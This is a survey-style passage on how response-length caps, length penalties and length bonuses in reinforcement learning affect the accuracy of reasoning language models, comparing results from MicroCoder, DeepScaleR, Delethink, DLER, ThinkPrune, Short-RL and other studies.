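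In the last row of the table, the cap stayed at 14,000 tokens but the batch was larger, so each update drew on more rollouts. This raised the fitted ceiling by exactly as much as the larger cap did. The ceiling at 14,000 tokens was therefore partly due to training settings other than the cap. None of the large runs combined both changes, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up or overlap. The model trained with the larger cap may also have scored higher just because it used more tokens per answer in the test.

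### When an early cap does lasting damage

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* that a low cap on response length can do more than slow learning, since starting with short rollouts to save compute and raising the cap later can fail. In their MicroCoder project, they trained small Qwen3 models, mostly a 4-billion-parameter "instruct" model, to write programs. This model writes shorter answers than its "thinking" version, but its responses tend to grow during training, while those of the older Qwen2.5 models stay level or shrink.

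Runs with higher length caps ended with more accurate models and longer responses. Runs that began with a low cap produced shorter and less varied responses, even after the researchers raised the cap. The tighter the first cap and the longer the model trained under it, the greater the damage, and past a certain point the model hardly recovered. Li and colleagues present these results in training curves without a table of scores, so it is hard to tell how many points of accuracy a model loses from an early cap.

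Variety here means the share of four-token sequences that occur only once across eight responses to a problem. Its loss may explain why the damage lasts. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model writes. Once a model has learned to give short, similar answers, it seldom produces a long attempt, so raising the length cap gives training almost nothing new to reward. This explanation is an inference from the curves, but it is consistent with how GRPO works.

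The harm from a length cap also depends on how training treats the responses that reach it. Excluding all of them from the update made responses grow quickly, but accuracy rose and then fell sharply. Penalizing all of them slowed the growth in length. MicroCoder's method excludes a response only if it reached the cap without giving a wrong answer, its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, and it is selected at random. The repetition condition keeps the penalty on responses stuck in a loop but allows those still making progress to be excluded. Excluding 30% of the eligible responses made length grow about as fast as excluding every cut-off response did.

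With a training cap of 4,000 tokens, this method did about as well as the rival methods with 6,000. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench scores after training with that cap.

| Training method | Tested with 4,000 tokens | Tested with 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34.1% | 34.7% |
| GRPO | 35.6% | 36.3% |
| DAPO | 35.9% | 36.3% |
| MicroCoder's method | 37.7% | 38.7% |

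MicroCoder also sets the sampling temperature differently, so not all of its lead comes from how it treats cut-off responses. Still, a model trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens did a little better when the test allowed twice as many, so the low cap did not wholly prevent it from benefiting from a higher limit later.

### DeepScaleR's shrinking responses

DeepScaleR seems to suggest the opposite. Its developers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on about 40,000 mathematics problems, deliberately starting with a low cap of 8,000 tokens per response. Training curves reprinted in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) show that during roughly the first 1,000 steps, under this cap, the reward rose while the average response got shorter. Qu and colleagues conclude that performance can rise without responses getting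 any longer.

The conclusion follows, at least for a model that already writes long traces, but it concerns only whether responses need to grow longer. The same curves suggest that allowing longer responses also helped, since reward and length both increased when DeepScaleR raised the cap to 16,000 tokens. Some of the earlier rise in reward may also have come from the model learning to finish within the 8,000-token cap rather than to reason better, because that cap would at first have cut off many of the distilled model's responses.

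Qu and colleagues also examined how well the model used its tokens at each stage. They stopped its reasoning at various points, made it answer, and measured how far its accuracy fell short of 100%. They call the average shortfall over the whole token budget normalised regret, and a low value means the model reaches right answers early. The model from the 8,000-token stage had lower regret than the model from the 16,000-token stage at nearly every budget. When they forced the earlier model to keep reasoning up to 16,000 tokens, its regret was about the same as the later model's.

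Regret is a poor guide to whether the second stage was worthwhile, because it depends on speed as well as accuracy. Suppose one model's accuracy is 20%, 30%, 35% and 35% when it has to answer after 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, and another's is 10%, 25%, 40% and 45%. Both have an average shortfall of 70 points, but the slower model ends up 10 points more accurate. So the extra room could have improved final accuracy even if regret stayed similar.

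Qu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the finished DeepScaleR model, using 919 old AIME problems and a cap of 16,000 tokens. Responses grew longer at the start, then stayed at around 5,000 tokens for most of the run. Average accuracy over five sets of problems rose from 54.5% to 55.0%. That gain is too small to be much evidence about whether larger gains need longer responses.

DeepScaleR's responses recovered their length after an early cap, but those of the MicroCoder models did not. This is probably because DeepScaleR's model had learned long reasoning from R1's traces before reinforcement learning began and could return to it, while the cap stopped MicroCoder's main model when it was still developing longer responses. DeepScaleR also raised its cap after about 1,000 steps, and Li and colleagues found that the harm increases with the time spent under a tight cap. The two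 projects trained on different subjects, so the explanation remains a guess until someone trains both kinds of model on the same problems with the same sequence of caps.

Developers also disagree about whether to start with a low cap when a model already reasons at length. According to Qu and colleagues, DeepScaleR's developers and others found that starting with a low cap and raising it gave better results than training at 16,000 tokens from the start. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) mentions in passing that the developers of GLM-4.5, a large open model, found that training in such stages hurt the final result. The schedule in *e3* may avoid some of this harm because it raises the cap as the problems get harder, and a low cap matters less while the solutions still fit under it.

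### One model under caps of 8,000, 12,000 and 24,000 tokens

Two other groups trained the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model under different caps and got quite different answers. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, mainly studied how a model can keep learning from problems it almost always solves. Their method starts each rollout partway through one of the model's rare wrong answers. For comparison, they trained the model normally on 2,147 problems of medium difficulty. They worried that their usual cap of 8,000 tokens put this comparison run at a disadvantage, so they repeated it with a cap of 12,000. Every model could use up to 32,000 tokens in the test.

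| | Before training | Cap of 8,000 | Cap of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 83.5% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| AMC 12 | 53.1% | 58.8% | 59.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 28.4% | 34.2% | 35.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 24.0% | 26.2% | 25.8% |
| HMMT 2025 | 14.2% | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| Average | 40.6% | 44.0% | 44.4% |

Training improved results by 3.4 points with the lower cap and 3.8 points with the higher one, so the extra 4,000 tokens added very little. The researchers' own method also gave the model some extra room, because it did not count the borrowed start of the wrong answer towards the cap. When they counted it, average accuracy fell only from 44.5% to 44.3%.

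The choice of problems probably made the lower cap harmless. Kim and colleagues picked problems that the starting model solved in 14 to 18 of 32 attempts. A model that succeeds half the time fails all 16 rollouts in a group only about once in 65,000 groups, so almost every group includes a correct answer to learn from.

Aghajohari and colleagues found a larger effect. They compared a cap of 8,000 tokens with a budget of 24,000 on DeepScaleR's training problems, without restricting these to problems the model solved about half the time. After 1,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model with the 8,000-token cap was consistently the weakest on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, scoring 5.5% lower than the best of the models with 24,000 tokens. Allowing it more tokens during testing did not make up the difference, because its accuracy levelled off at about the length used in training.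 For this model, 8,000 tokens were enough on problems of medium difficulty but not on a broader and harder set.

### Long reasoning in short windows

The best of those models could write 24,000 tokens in total but never had more than about 8,000 of them in context at once. A cap normally limits both how much a model can write and how much of its own text it has in context while writing. Aghajohari and colleagues separated these two limits with a method called Delethink.

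1. The model reads the problem and reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it has not finished, the software deletes everything except the problem, the first hundred or so tokens of the reasoning and the last 4,000.
3. The model continues from there for up to another 4,000 tokens, and the software deletes the older text again.
4. After at most five rounds, with 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens written, the checker marks the final answer. The resulting advantage applies to all the rounds.

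The resulting model is called a Markovian thinker, after the mathematical term for a process whose next step depends only on its present state. The model learns what to carry forward without being told, because a trace succeeds only if the end of each round contains the information needed for the next, and training reinforces the traces that succeed. Unlike the summary loop in *Reasoning Cache*, Delethink keeps the model's latest reasoning word for word.

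Delethink reasons in rounds mainly to reduce computation. As a language model writes, it compares each new token with every earlier token in view, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. An ordinary trace of 24,000 tokens requires about 288 million comparisons. Delethink requires about 160 million for the same amount of reasoning, including rereading the text carried over between rounds. At 96,000 tokens, the figures are about 4.6 billion and 0.74 billion.

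At 24,000 tokens, Delethink shortened each training step only modestly, from 248.5 seconds to 215, because much of a model's computation does not depend on how much text is in view. For responses averaging 94,000 tokens, the researchers estimate that training would take 7 months on a single H100 processor with Delethink and 27 months without it.

The short window did not reduce accuracy. Delethink did better than ordinary training with a 24,000-token cap on the three mathematics competitions, and matched or slightly beat it on graduate-level science questions and programming. The comparison looks fair because the researchers tuned the settings for the ordinary method, used the same ones for Delethink, and drew 256 answers to each problem to reduce noise in the scores.

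Delethink's model also kept improving when it was allowed far more tokens at test time than in training. Its accuracy rose up to 128,000 tokens, and it solved some AIME 2025 problems only after reasoning for as many as 140,000. The model from ordinary training levelled off at about 24,000. Setlur and colleagues regard this kind of extrapolation as the mark of real search. Delethink's model may extrapolate because it never has more than 8,000 tokens of its own text in context, so generating the 100,000th token is much like generating the 10,000th.

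Shrinking the window further to 4,000 tokens, with the same total, made the results only slightly worse. With 2,000, the model started at a much lower accuracy and never caught up, though it still ended more accurate than the original model. The researchers also extended the total to 96,000 tokens and trained for 150 more steps on harder problems. The model then scored 49% on AIME 2024, averaging 36,000 tokens per answer. This matched or beat the 24,000-token version tested with a limit of 128,000 tokens, but the harder problems may account for some of the gain.

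All of this training started from a model that could already reason. The distilled model kept most of its accuracy in Delethink's rounds without further training, so reinforcement learning had plenty of successful traces to learn from at the start. Two larger reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also did nearly as well in rounds of 16,000 tokens as with their whole trace in view. Crosswords were harder for them because a solver has to remember every word already filled in. Both models did about as well as usual on 7-by-7 grids but worse on 14-by-14 ones.

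For this model and these problems, accuracy therefore depended on the total amount of reasoning in training. Cutting the total to 8,000 tokens lowered accuracy, but cutting only the window to 8,000 did not.

### Three problems in one short rollout

Yang and colleagues instead tried to make a small token limit sufficient by changing how each rollout is rewarded. Their method, Concurrent Constraint Reinforcement, gives the model three problems in one prompt and 8,000 tokens for all of them. The accuracy reward is the share of the three that the model answers correctly, so if the cap cuts the response off during the third problem, the first two answers still count.

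They give an example in which the cap cuts off all four rollouts in a group, after zero, one, two and one right answers.

| Rollout | Right answers before the cut-off | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

With one problem per rollout, four cut-off responses would have taught the model nothing. Here it can still learn that the third rollout was better than the first. The method also discourages waste without a length penalty, because tokens spent on needless checks of one problem are no longer available for the next. If extra reasoning raises the chance of solving the first problem by 10 points but leaves no tokens for a second problem that the model would have solved 60% of the time, the expected number of correct answers falls by 0.5.

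The method can still be left without a training signal. It needs a token cap that leaves room for at least one answer, and rollouts that differ in how many problems they get right. A long first problem can use up all the tokens before the model gives any answer. Cut-off responses must also stay in the update, since removing them, as DAPO does, would discard the partial credit.

The researchers trained two reasoning models this way on 3,000 mathematics problems. They compared the resources used with those for ordinary GRPO, which gave each problem its own rollout of up to 32,000 tokens. The accuracy figures are averages over nine tests, with one problem per prompt.

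| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per training step, ordinary GRPO | 975,464 | 793,832 |
| Tokens per training step, three problems per rollout | 174,957 | 165,788 |
| Accuracy before training | 75.3% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy after training on three problems per rollout | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy after ordinary GRPO | not reported | not reported |

Tokens per step fell by 82% for the smaller model and 79% for the larger one, and both models were slightly more accurate after training. But the last row lacks the figures that would show whether the short cap lowered the result. Yang and colleagues compared the 32,000-token runs only on compute, so those runs may have produced better models. Using less compute per step also may not reduce the total, since a method that improves the model less per step needs more steps.

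The gains are also uncertain. The AIME scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests that each model answered each problem only once. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 21 to 25 correct answers out of 30 on AIME 2025, and that test accounts for more than half of its average gain. On the same test, the larger model dropped from 20 to 18.

The larger model's training curves also leave it unclear whether its reasoning improved. Its average accuracy reward rose from 0.142 over the first 50 steps to 0.509 over the last 50, while the average rollout, covering all three problems, shrank from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens. The model could have produced similar curves by learning to fit three answers under the cap, without reasoning any better. The small gain on single problems suggests that most of the rise came from fitting in more answers.

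Models trained under a short cap can evidently still reason at length. After training in which three problems shared 8,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 14,539 tokens on each AIME 2024 problem, down from 18,082, and its score there stayed at 83.3%. It is unclear whether sharing the cap made this possible, because the researchers did not train a model on single problems with the same 8,000-token cap. Kim and colleagues did, but with a smaller model, which improved by 3.4 points.

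## Can long reasoning be shortened afterwards without loss?

Researchers test whether a finished model still needs its long traces by training it further with a reward that favours short responses. In a small example, Fatemi and colleagues' second phase of training, on eight problems, cut the text by about half and lowered mathematics scores by one to three points. Larger experiments have often cut more without lowering average accuracy, although accuracy on hard problems sometimes fell.

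### How a length penalty changes the advantages

One penalty in Nohara and colleagues' sweep, on right answers that are long for their problem, comes from Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025):

$$R = c\left[1 - \alpha f\left(\frac{n-\mu}{s}\right)\right], \qquad f(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the response's length, and μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of right answers to the same problem. The function *f* rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The strength of the penalty, α, is below 1, so a right answer always earns a higher reward than a wrong one. Because lengths are compared only within a problem, long solutions to a hard problem are penalized no more on average than short solutions to an easy one.

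Truncation simply uses a tight cap of *L* tokens as the penalty:

$$R = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } n \le L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese reasoning model, instead scored each response by its position between the shortest and longest in its group:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

A right answer earns its usual reward plus λ. A wrong answer earns λ if that is negative and nothing otherwise.

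Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) adapted this formula in *Shorten After You're Right* for a method called Short-RL. They compute λ among right answers only, give the full bonus of ½ to any right answer that is no more than a set amount longer than the shortest, and apply no length term to wrong answers. They also switch the length term off whenever accuracy on the current batch of problems is more than a few points below its best so far. They describe this as waiting until accuracy is stable, but the rule can allow the length term from the first step and mainly suspends it when accuracy dips.

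Suppose a model gives two correct answers, 2,000 and 6,000 tokens long, and two wrong ones, 3,000 and 8,000 tokens long. The table shows each answer's reward minus the group's average, with α set to 0.4 and a truncation target of 4,000 tokens. The Kimi and Short-RL columns add the length term at full weight to a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

| Response | No penalty | Arora and Zanette | Truncation | Kimi | Short-RL, when active |
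|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, 2,000 tokens | +0.50 | +0.49 | +0.75 | +1.04 | +1.00 |
| right, 6,000 tokens | +0.50 | +0.31 | −0.25 | +0.38 | 0 |
| wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| wrong, 8,000 tokens | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.96 | −0.50 |

Truncation again scores the longer right answer as wrong. Kimi's penalty discourages the long wrong answer twice as strongly as the short one, so a model that mostly fails learns to give short wrong answers. Wrong answers usually lead a model to write longer responses and keep searching, and the penalty works against this.

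The other penalties can also make a long correct answer's advantage negative. For example, if all four responses were correct, Arora and Zanette's penalty would give the longest a below-average reward. *DRPO* (2025) treats this as a general flaw in combining length rewards with group comparisons. It handles correct and incorrect answers separately, so that a penalty can shrink a correct answer's advantage but never make it negative.

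GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the problem worse. If every response is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer then has an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}$$

whatever the value of α, so a mild penalty pushes as hard as a severe one. Arora and Zanette tried the division, and both length and accuracy fell quickly. They left it out of their main runs and compared each reward with the average of the others in its group.

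Those runs started from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models distilled from R1 and lasted only 100 steps. With α at 0.1, the 7B model's responses to MATH problems fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1 point. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2 points. The penalty did not cause all of the shortening, because responses also shrank with α at zero. Compared with that unpenalised run, setting α to 0.2 cut token use by 77% on grade-school problems but only 22% on AIME.

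### DLER: plain truncation with three repairs

In *DLER*, Liu and colleagues argue that truncation lowered accuracy in earlier work because of faults in the training method. They trained the same two distilled models on DeepScaleR's 40,000 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and a cap of 4,000 tokens, then tested them with a cap of 32,000.

DLER attributes one problem with training under a tight length cap to GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. Whether a rollout earns a reward depends partly on whether it finishes within the cap, and the division magnifies rare outcomes. A lone success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 3.9, while each success in an evenly split group gets 1. DLER divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, which reduces the ratio between the two advantages from 3.9 to 1.9. With ordinary GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept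 falling. With the batch-wide version, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher at a similar length.

The experiment supports this remedy better than the accompanying proof does. Liu and colleagues try to show that noisier rewards make GRPO's advantages more biased, but one step in the proof assumes that dividing by a larger standard deviation gives a larger result.

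Another fault is a loss of variety in the model's output, known as entropy collapse. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a fixed proportion, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% in one round of updates, but one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. The tokens that hit this limit were often words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning. DLER raises the limit on increases to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%. With this change, variety dropped at first and then recovered.

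The remaining fault is that too few groups of rollouts are useful for training. At the start, nearly half the problems received no reward on any of their 16 rollouts, mostly because every rollout exceeded the cap. Later, about 40% of problems received full reward on every rollout. DLER discards both kinds of group and draws new problems until the batch is full, which requires extra rollouts. Responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cap, without this step, but when it was included they first shrank and then grew again to use more of the allowance.

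The discarded groups have zero advantages, so they cannot push the model in any direction, although Liu and colleagues say that they bias it towards short answers. Replacing these groups probably helps because each update then contains more problems the model can learn from, including some that need longer solutions.

The table shows accuracy before and after training with all three remedies. The 8-billion-parameter model is from Nvidia's Nemotron series. Liu and colleagues trained it with a slightly looser cap of 6,000 tokens and an even higher upper limit on updates.

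| | 1.5B accuracy | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens | 8B accuracy | 8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3% → 87.0% | 93.6% → 94.2% | 3,999 → 1,634 | 95.4% → 95.0% | 3,069 → 1,843 |
| AMC | 62.0% → 70.5% | 82.9% → 84.4% | 7,461 → 2,512 | 88.3% → 88.5% | 6,228 → 2,850 |
| Minerva | 38.4% → 43.6% | 49.8% → 53.9% | 5,199 → 2,058 | 52.4% → 54.3% | 4,031 → 2,276 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.1% → 48.3% | 58.2% → 60.5% | 8,837 → 2,592 | 64.3% → 65.6% | 6,755 → 2,843 |
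| AIME 2024 | 29.8% → 34.4% | 55.4% → 55.6% | 13,241 → 3,230 | 66.4% → 63.5% | 9,899 → 3,867 |

Average response length fell by 77% in the 1.5B model and 69% in the 7B model, and neither lost accuracy on any of the five sets. Liu and colleagues also combined the same recipe with more elaborate penalties, but these only traded accuracy against length, and none gave both higher accuracy and shorter responses than truncation.

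The 8B model lost nearly 3 points on AIME, the hardest set. Liu and colleagues suspect that public training problems were too easy for it. They recovered the loss by scaling down the largest weight changes and adding them to the original model. This lengthened its AIME responses again, to about 5,000 tokens.

"Without loss" here means no less accurate than the model before training. Reinforcement learning on 40,000 problems would probably have improved the distilled models anyway, so a fairer comparison is with similar training that allowed longer responses. DeepScaleR allows a rough version of this comparison because it was trained from the same 1.5B model on the same problems. In tests by another group, DeepScaleR scored 40.3% on AIME 2024 with about 9,500 tokens per response, while DLER scored 34.4% with about 3,600. On MATH-500, they scored 88.5% and 87.0%. The two projects differed in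 other ways, but the gap on AIME suggests that shortening the responses lost some of the accuracy reinforcement learning could have added.

### Fewer problems within reach

The DLER version of the 7B model scored about the same as the original on AIME when each answered once, but lower when each had several tries. With 16 answers to each problem, the original solved 83.3% of the problems at least once and the DLER version solved 75.2%. The DLER version needed 256 answers per problem to reach 83.3%.

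Liu and colleagues emphasise speed. Their model produced those 256 short answers in parallel in 85 seconds, while the original took 221 seconds to produce 16 long ones. But the short answers came to about 830,000 tokens per problem and the long ones to about 210,000. Multiplying the number of answers by their average length gives a comparison at roughly equal numbers of tokens:

| Tokens per problem | Original 7B model | DLER version |
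|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 55.4% (1 answer) | 66.7% (4 answers) |
| 53,000 | 77.8% (4 answers) | 75.2% (16 answers) |
| 105,000 | 81.3% (8 answers) | 77.7% (32 answers) |
| 210,000 | 83.3% (16 answers) | 79.6% (64 answers) |

Short answers work better with a small budget and long answers with a large one, provided there is a way to pick out the right answer. The differences in the lower rows are only about one AIME problem each, but they are all in the same direction. This suggests that there are a few problems the original model solved fairly often and the shortened model rarely solves.

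Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, report a similar pattern. They developed their method on the distilled 1.5B model, then applied it to six Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, all of which already wrote thousands of tokens per problem. On AIME 2025, responses shrank by 23% to 47%, and average accuracy held steady or rose in every model. The smallest model's accuracy rose most, from 13.3% to 24.6%. But the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries fell in three of the four models with 4 billion parameters or more. For the 30B model, it fell from 83.3% to 76.7%, a loss of two problems.

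The training runs on the 1.5B model had two stages. In the first, responses shrank rapidly from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000. In the second, accuracy recovered while length stayed nearly constant. An experiment that stops during the first stage would therefore overstate how much shortening reduces accuracy.

Training only on problems that the model solved at most half the time made its responses collapse and its accuracy fall, while training only on easier ones worked about as well as using the full set, even on AIME. The hard problems yielded too few rewards, a shortage that DLER addresses by replacing uninformative groups. Leaving all wrong answers out of the update also caused a collapse, because the remaining answers were all right and only the short ones were rewarded, so the model could learn only that short responses are better.

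### Losses in models that had already finished training

Truncation has reduced accuracy more in some other experiments, particularly with stronger models. *THINKPRUNE* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary GRPO on 2,470 old competition problems and lowered the cap from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The starting models were the distilled 1.5B model and two that had already been through reinforcement learning, DeepScaleR and QwQ-32B.

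| | Distilled 1.5B | DeepScaleR 1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.9% → 83.2% | 88.5% → 86.9% | 95.1% → 93.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 70.3% → 73.2% | 81.2% → 79.4% | 97.5% → 95.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.7% → 46.2% | 52.7% → 50.1% | 71.1% → 67.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4% → 27.1% | 40.3% → 36.5% | 78.8% → 72.5% |
| Average tokens | 10,355 → 3,574 | 5,914 → 3,370 | 8,763 → 4,494 |

Every model's largest loss was on AIME. The distilled model improved on the other three sets, but the two models that had already been through reinforcement learning got worse on all four. A model trained only to imitate R1 can still gain from reinforcement learning, which may hide the loss from shortening. A fully trained model has less to gain, so more of the loss shows. This could also explain DLER's loss on Nemotron.

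Hou and colleagues accepted part of the loss deliberately. At each stage, they chose the model with the shortest responses among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy on earlier AIME problems. Cutting QwQ-32B's responses on AIME 2024 from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 reduced its accuracy little, but further cuts reduced it sharply. None of the models kept strictly to its training cap. The distilled model still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME after training with a cap of 2,000, so it continued to reason longer when a problem was hard.

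The words that disappeared from its traces mostly expressed hesitation and self-correction. Checking phrases became slightly rarer, and calculation phrases became slightly more common.

*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later tested ThinkPrune with a much tighter cap of 1,000 tokens and compared accuracy on individual problems. Among the grade-school problems whose answers became shorter, accuracy fell on 34% and rose on 20%. Some of these changes are due to chance, since the paper compared only 16 answers per problem, and accuracy fell on 20% even with its own, gentler method. Still, accuracy fell on more problems than it rose on, which shows that shortening can damage some answers while improving others. An average would partly hide this.

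Much of the loss of accuracy probably occurs late in shortening, when little padding remains. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness during training with a length penalty. Long responses were more often wrong at first, but this link weakened as responses shrank, so penalising length did less and less to favour correct answers. Stronger penalties also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

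If a length penalty cuts useful steps along with padding, a more selective penalty should do better. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of the right answer and puts most of the penalty on steps that add little. This method shortened reasoning by 64.3% on average and raised accuracy by 5.7% compared with the starting model.

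### Compressing a skill and acquiring it

The models in DLER, ThinkPrune, and Arora and Zanette's experiments had already learned to reason from long traces or through earlier reinforcement learning. A length penalty could therefore work by making the shorter of their existing solutions more common, which would explain how 100 training steps could remove a third of the text. The experiments show that a model can shorten its reasoning after learning a skill, but they don't show whether it could have learned the skill from short responses.

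Arora and Zanette's first attempt also shows that long traces do not guarantee skill. They fine-tuned two small Qwen2.5 models on traces from an early version of QwQ. The models wrote much longer and more elaborate reasoning, but scored lower on MATH and AIME than the ordinary instruct versions. The penalty shortened their traces too, but the researchers set these results aside because they saw little value in shortening a model's traces when a model that never learned to write long ones does better.

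To study how a length penalty affects learning, researchers have to apply it while a model that starts with short answers is still learning, and some of the clearest failures come from such runs. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) subtracted 0.005 from the reward for every token while training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that initially solved grade-school problems in about 78 tokens. After 50 steps, the model's responses averaged 29 tokens and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%.

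The size of the penalty explains much of this. At 0.005 per token, saving 20 tokens is worth as much as a 10-point increase in the chance of a right answer. Training therefore raised the model's average test reward under this formula from 0.15 to 0.21, even though its accuracy collapsed. A smaller penalty might have done less harm, but a 78-token solution has little padding to remove.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a recommendation model that reasons for about 50 tokens before it writes a query. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the quality of its queries from 65.5% to 73.2%, and its reasoning grew from 52 tokens to 62. With a constant length penalty, quality first reached 72.8% with a median of 6 tokens of reasoning. As training continued, the model almost stopped reasoning, and quality fell to 64.8%. Most of the gain evidently did not require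 longer reasoning, but a constant penalty can erase that gain as training continues.

A length penalty can also help a short-answer model. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a yes-or-no task about stories. Subtracting up to half a point for length made its responses shorter and more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

Yuan and colleagues ran the most informative experiments, because three of their four started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that gives short answers. One of these three used logic puzzles involving two to eight people, with a cap of 4,096 tokens.

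| Length term in the reward | Accuracy | Average tokens over training | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Kimi's, added after ordinary training | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
| Arora and Zanette's | 68% | 772 | 843 |
| ThinkPrune-style | 76% | 832 | 793 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 889 | 535 |

Short-RL reduced the average length over training by 40% and raised accuracy by 14 points. The finished model's responses were 80% shorter than those of the model trained without a length term. Some of the accuracy gain may come from finishing more answers, since a model that averages 2,632 tokens is likely to hit a 4,096-token cap on harder puzzles.

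On mathematics, Short-RL mostly preserved accuracy. Starting from the distilled 1.5B model, it cut average training length by 33%, and average accuracy went from 47.2% to 48.0%. In two experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, it cut length by 11% in one, where accuracy went from 43.0% to 42.9%, and by 21% in the other, where accuracy went from 42.2% to 43.9%. The Qwen2.5-7B answers averaged only about 700 tokens without a length penalty, so there was less to cut.

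Arora and Zanette's length penalty did badly in all four of Yuan and colleagues' experiments. With the distilled 1.5B model, MATH-500 accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 81.4% after training without a length term. Arora and Zanette had found only modest losses with moderate penalties. However, Yuan and colleagues used GRPO for their mathematics runs, so they may have reintroduced the division by the standard deviation that Arora and Zanette warn against.

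In the logic runs, a base model that gives short answers learned a skill while a penalty limited the length of its responses, but this doesn't show that it could have learned from short responses throughout. Short-RL's responses averaged 889 tokens over all of training but 535 at the end, so they must have been longer earlier. When Yuan and colleagues applied the penalty regardless of accuracy, responses were even shorter but accuracy was worse. The miniature learner in *e3* followed a similar course.

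Kimi's penalty had very different effects depending on when Yuan and colleagues applied it. When they used it from the first step of training on logic puzzles, response length quickly collapsed and accuracy became unstable or fell. When they added it after ordinary training, responses shrank from 2,632 tokens to 763 and accuracy rose slightly. The early collapse does not necessarily mean that the model needed long responses to learn, because the penalty also punishes long wrong answers. Applying it only to right answers prevented the worst of the collapse, though *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes the reason as an open question.

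## Does rewarding length directly raise accuracy?

If longer reasoning makes models more accurate, rewarding length should raise accuracy. Researchers have tried several such rewards, from a bonus for every token, which fails quickly, to rewards that lengthen only wrong answers.

### A bonus for every token

The simplest reward adds a response's share of the maximum length to its mark for correctness:

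$$R = c + \frac{n}{L}$$

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the response's length and *L* is the cap. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this reward in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. By step 54 the cap was cutting off 52.9% of responses, and accuracy fell badly as a result.

The formula makes this outcome likely. A response that reaches the length cap without giving an answer earns 1, while a correct answer a fifth as long earns only 1.2. When the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO magnifies even small differences in reward.

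He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with the same reward. The models' responses got longer, but later in training the growth tended to coincide with the models repeating themselves. With the opposite reward, *c* − *n*/*L*, the 4-billion-parameter model's responses first shrank but then grew again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer.

### Lengthening only the wrong answers

A more selective reward encourages longer answers only when the model is wrong, and either ignores length or favours short answers when it is right. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used an early version in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They rewarded short right answers more than long ones, and penalised short wrong answers more than long ones. Their main starting model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that they had fine-tuned on traces from QwQ, so it was a thinking base.

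With an ordinary reward for correctness, this model's responses grew past the 16,000-token limit, and its accuracy in training collapsed. The new reward kept response length and training accuracy stable and improved test scores. This is weak support for rewarding length, because ordinary training was already making the responses too long, and the new reward probably helped by limiting their growth.

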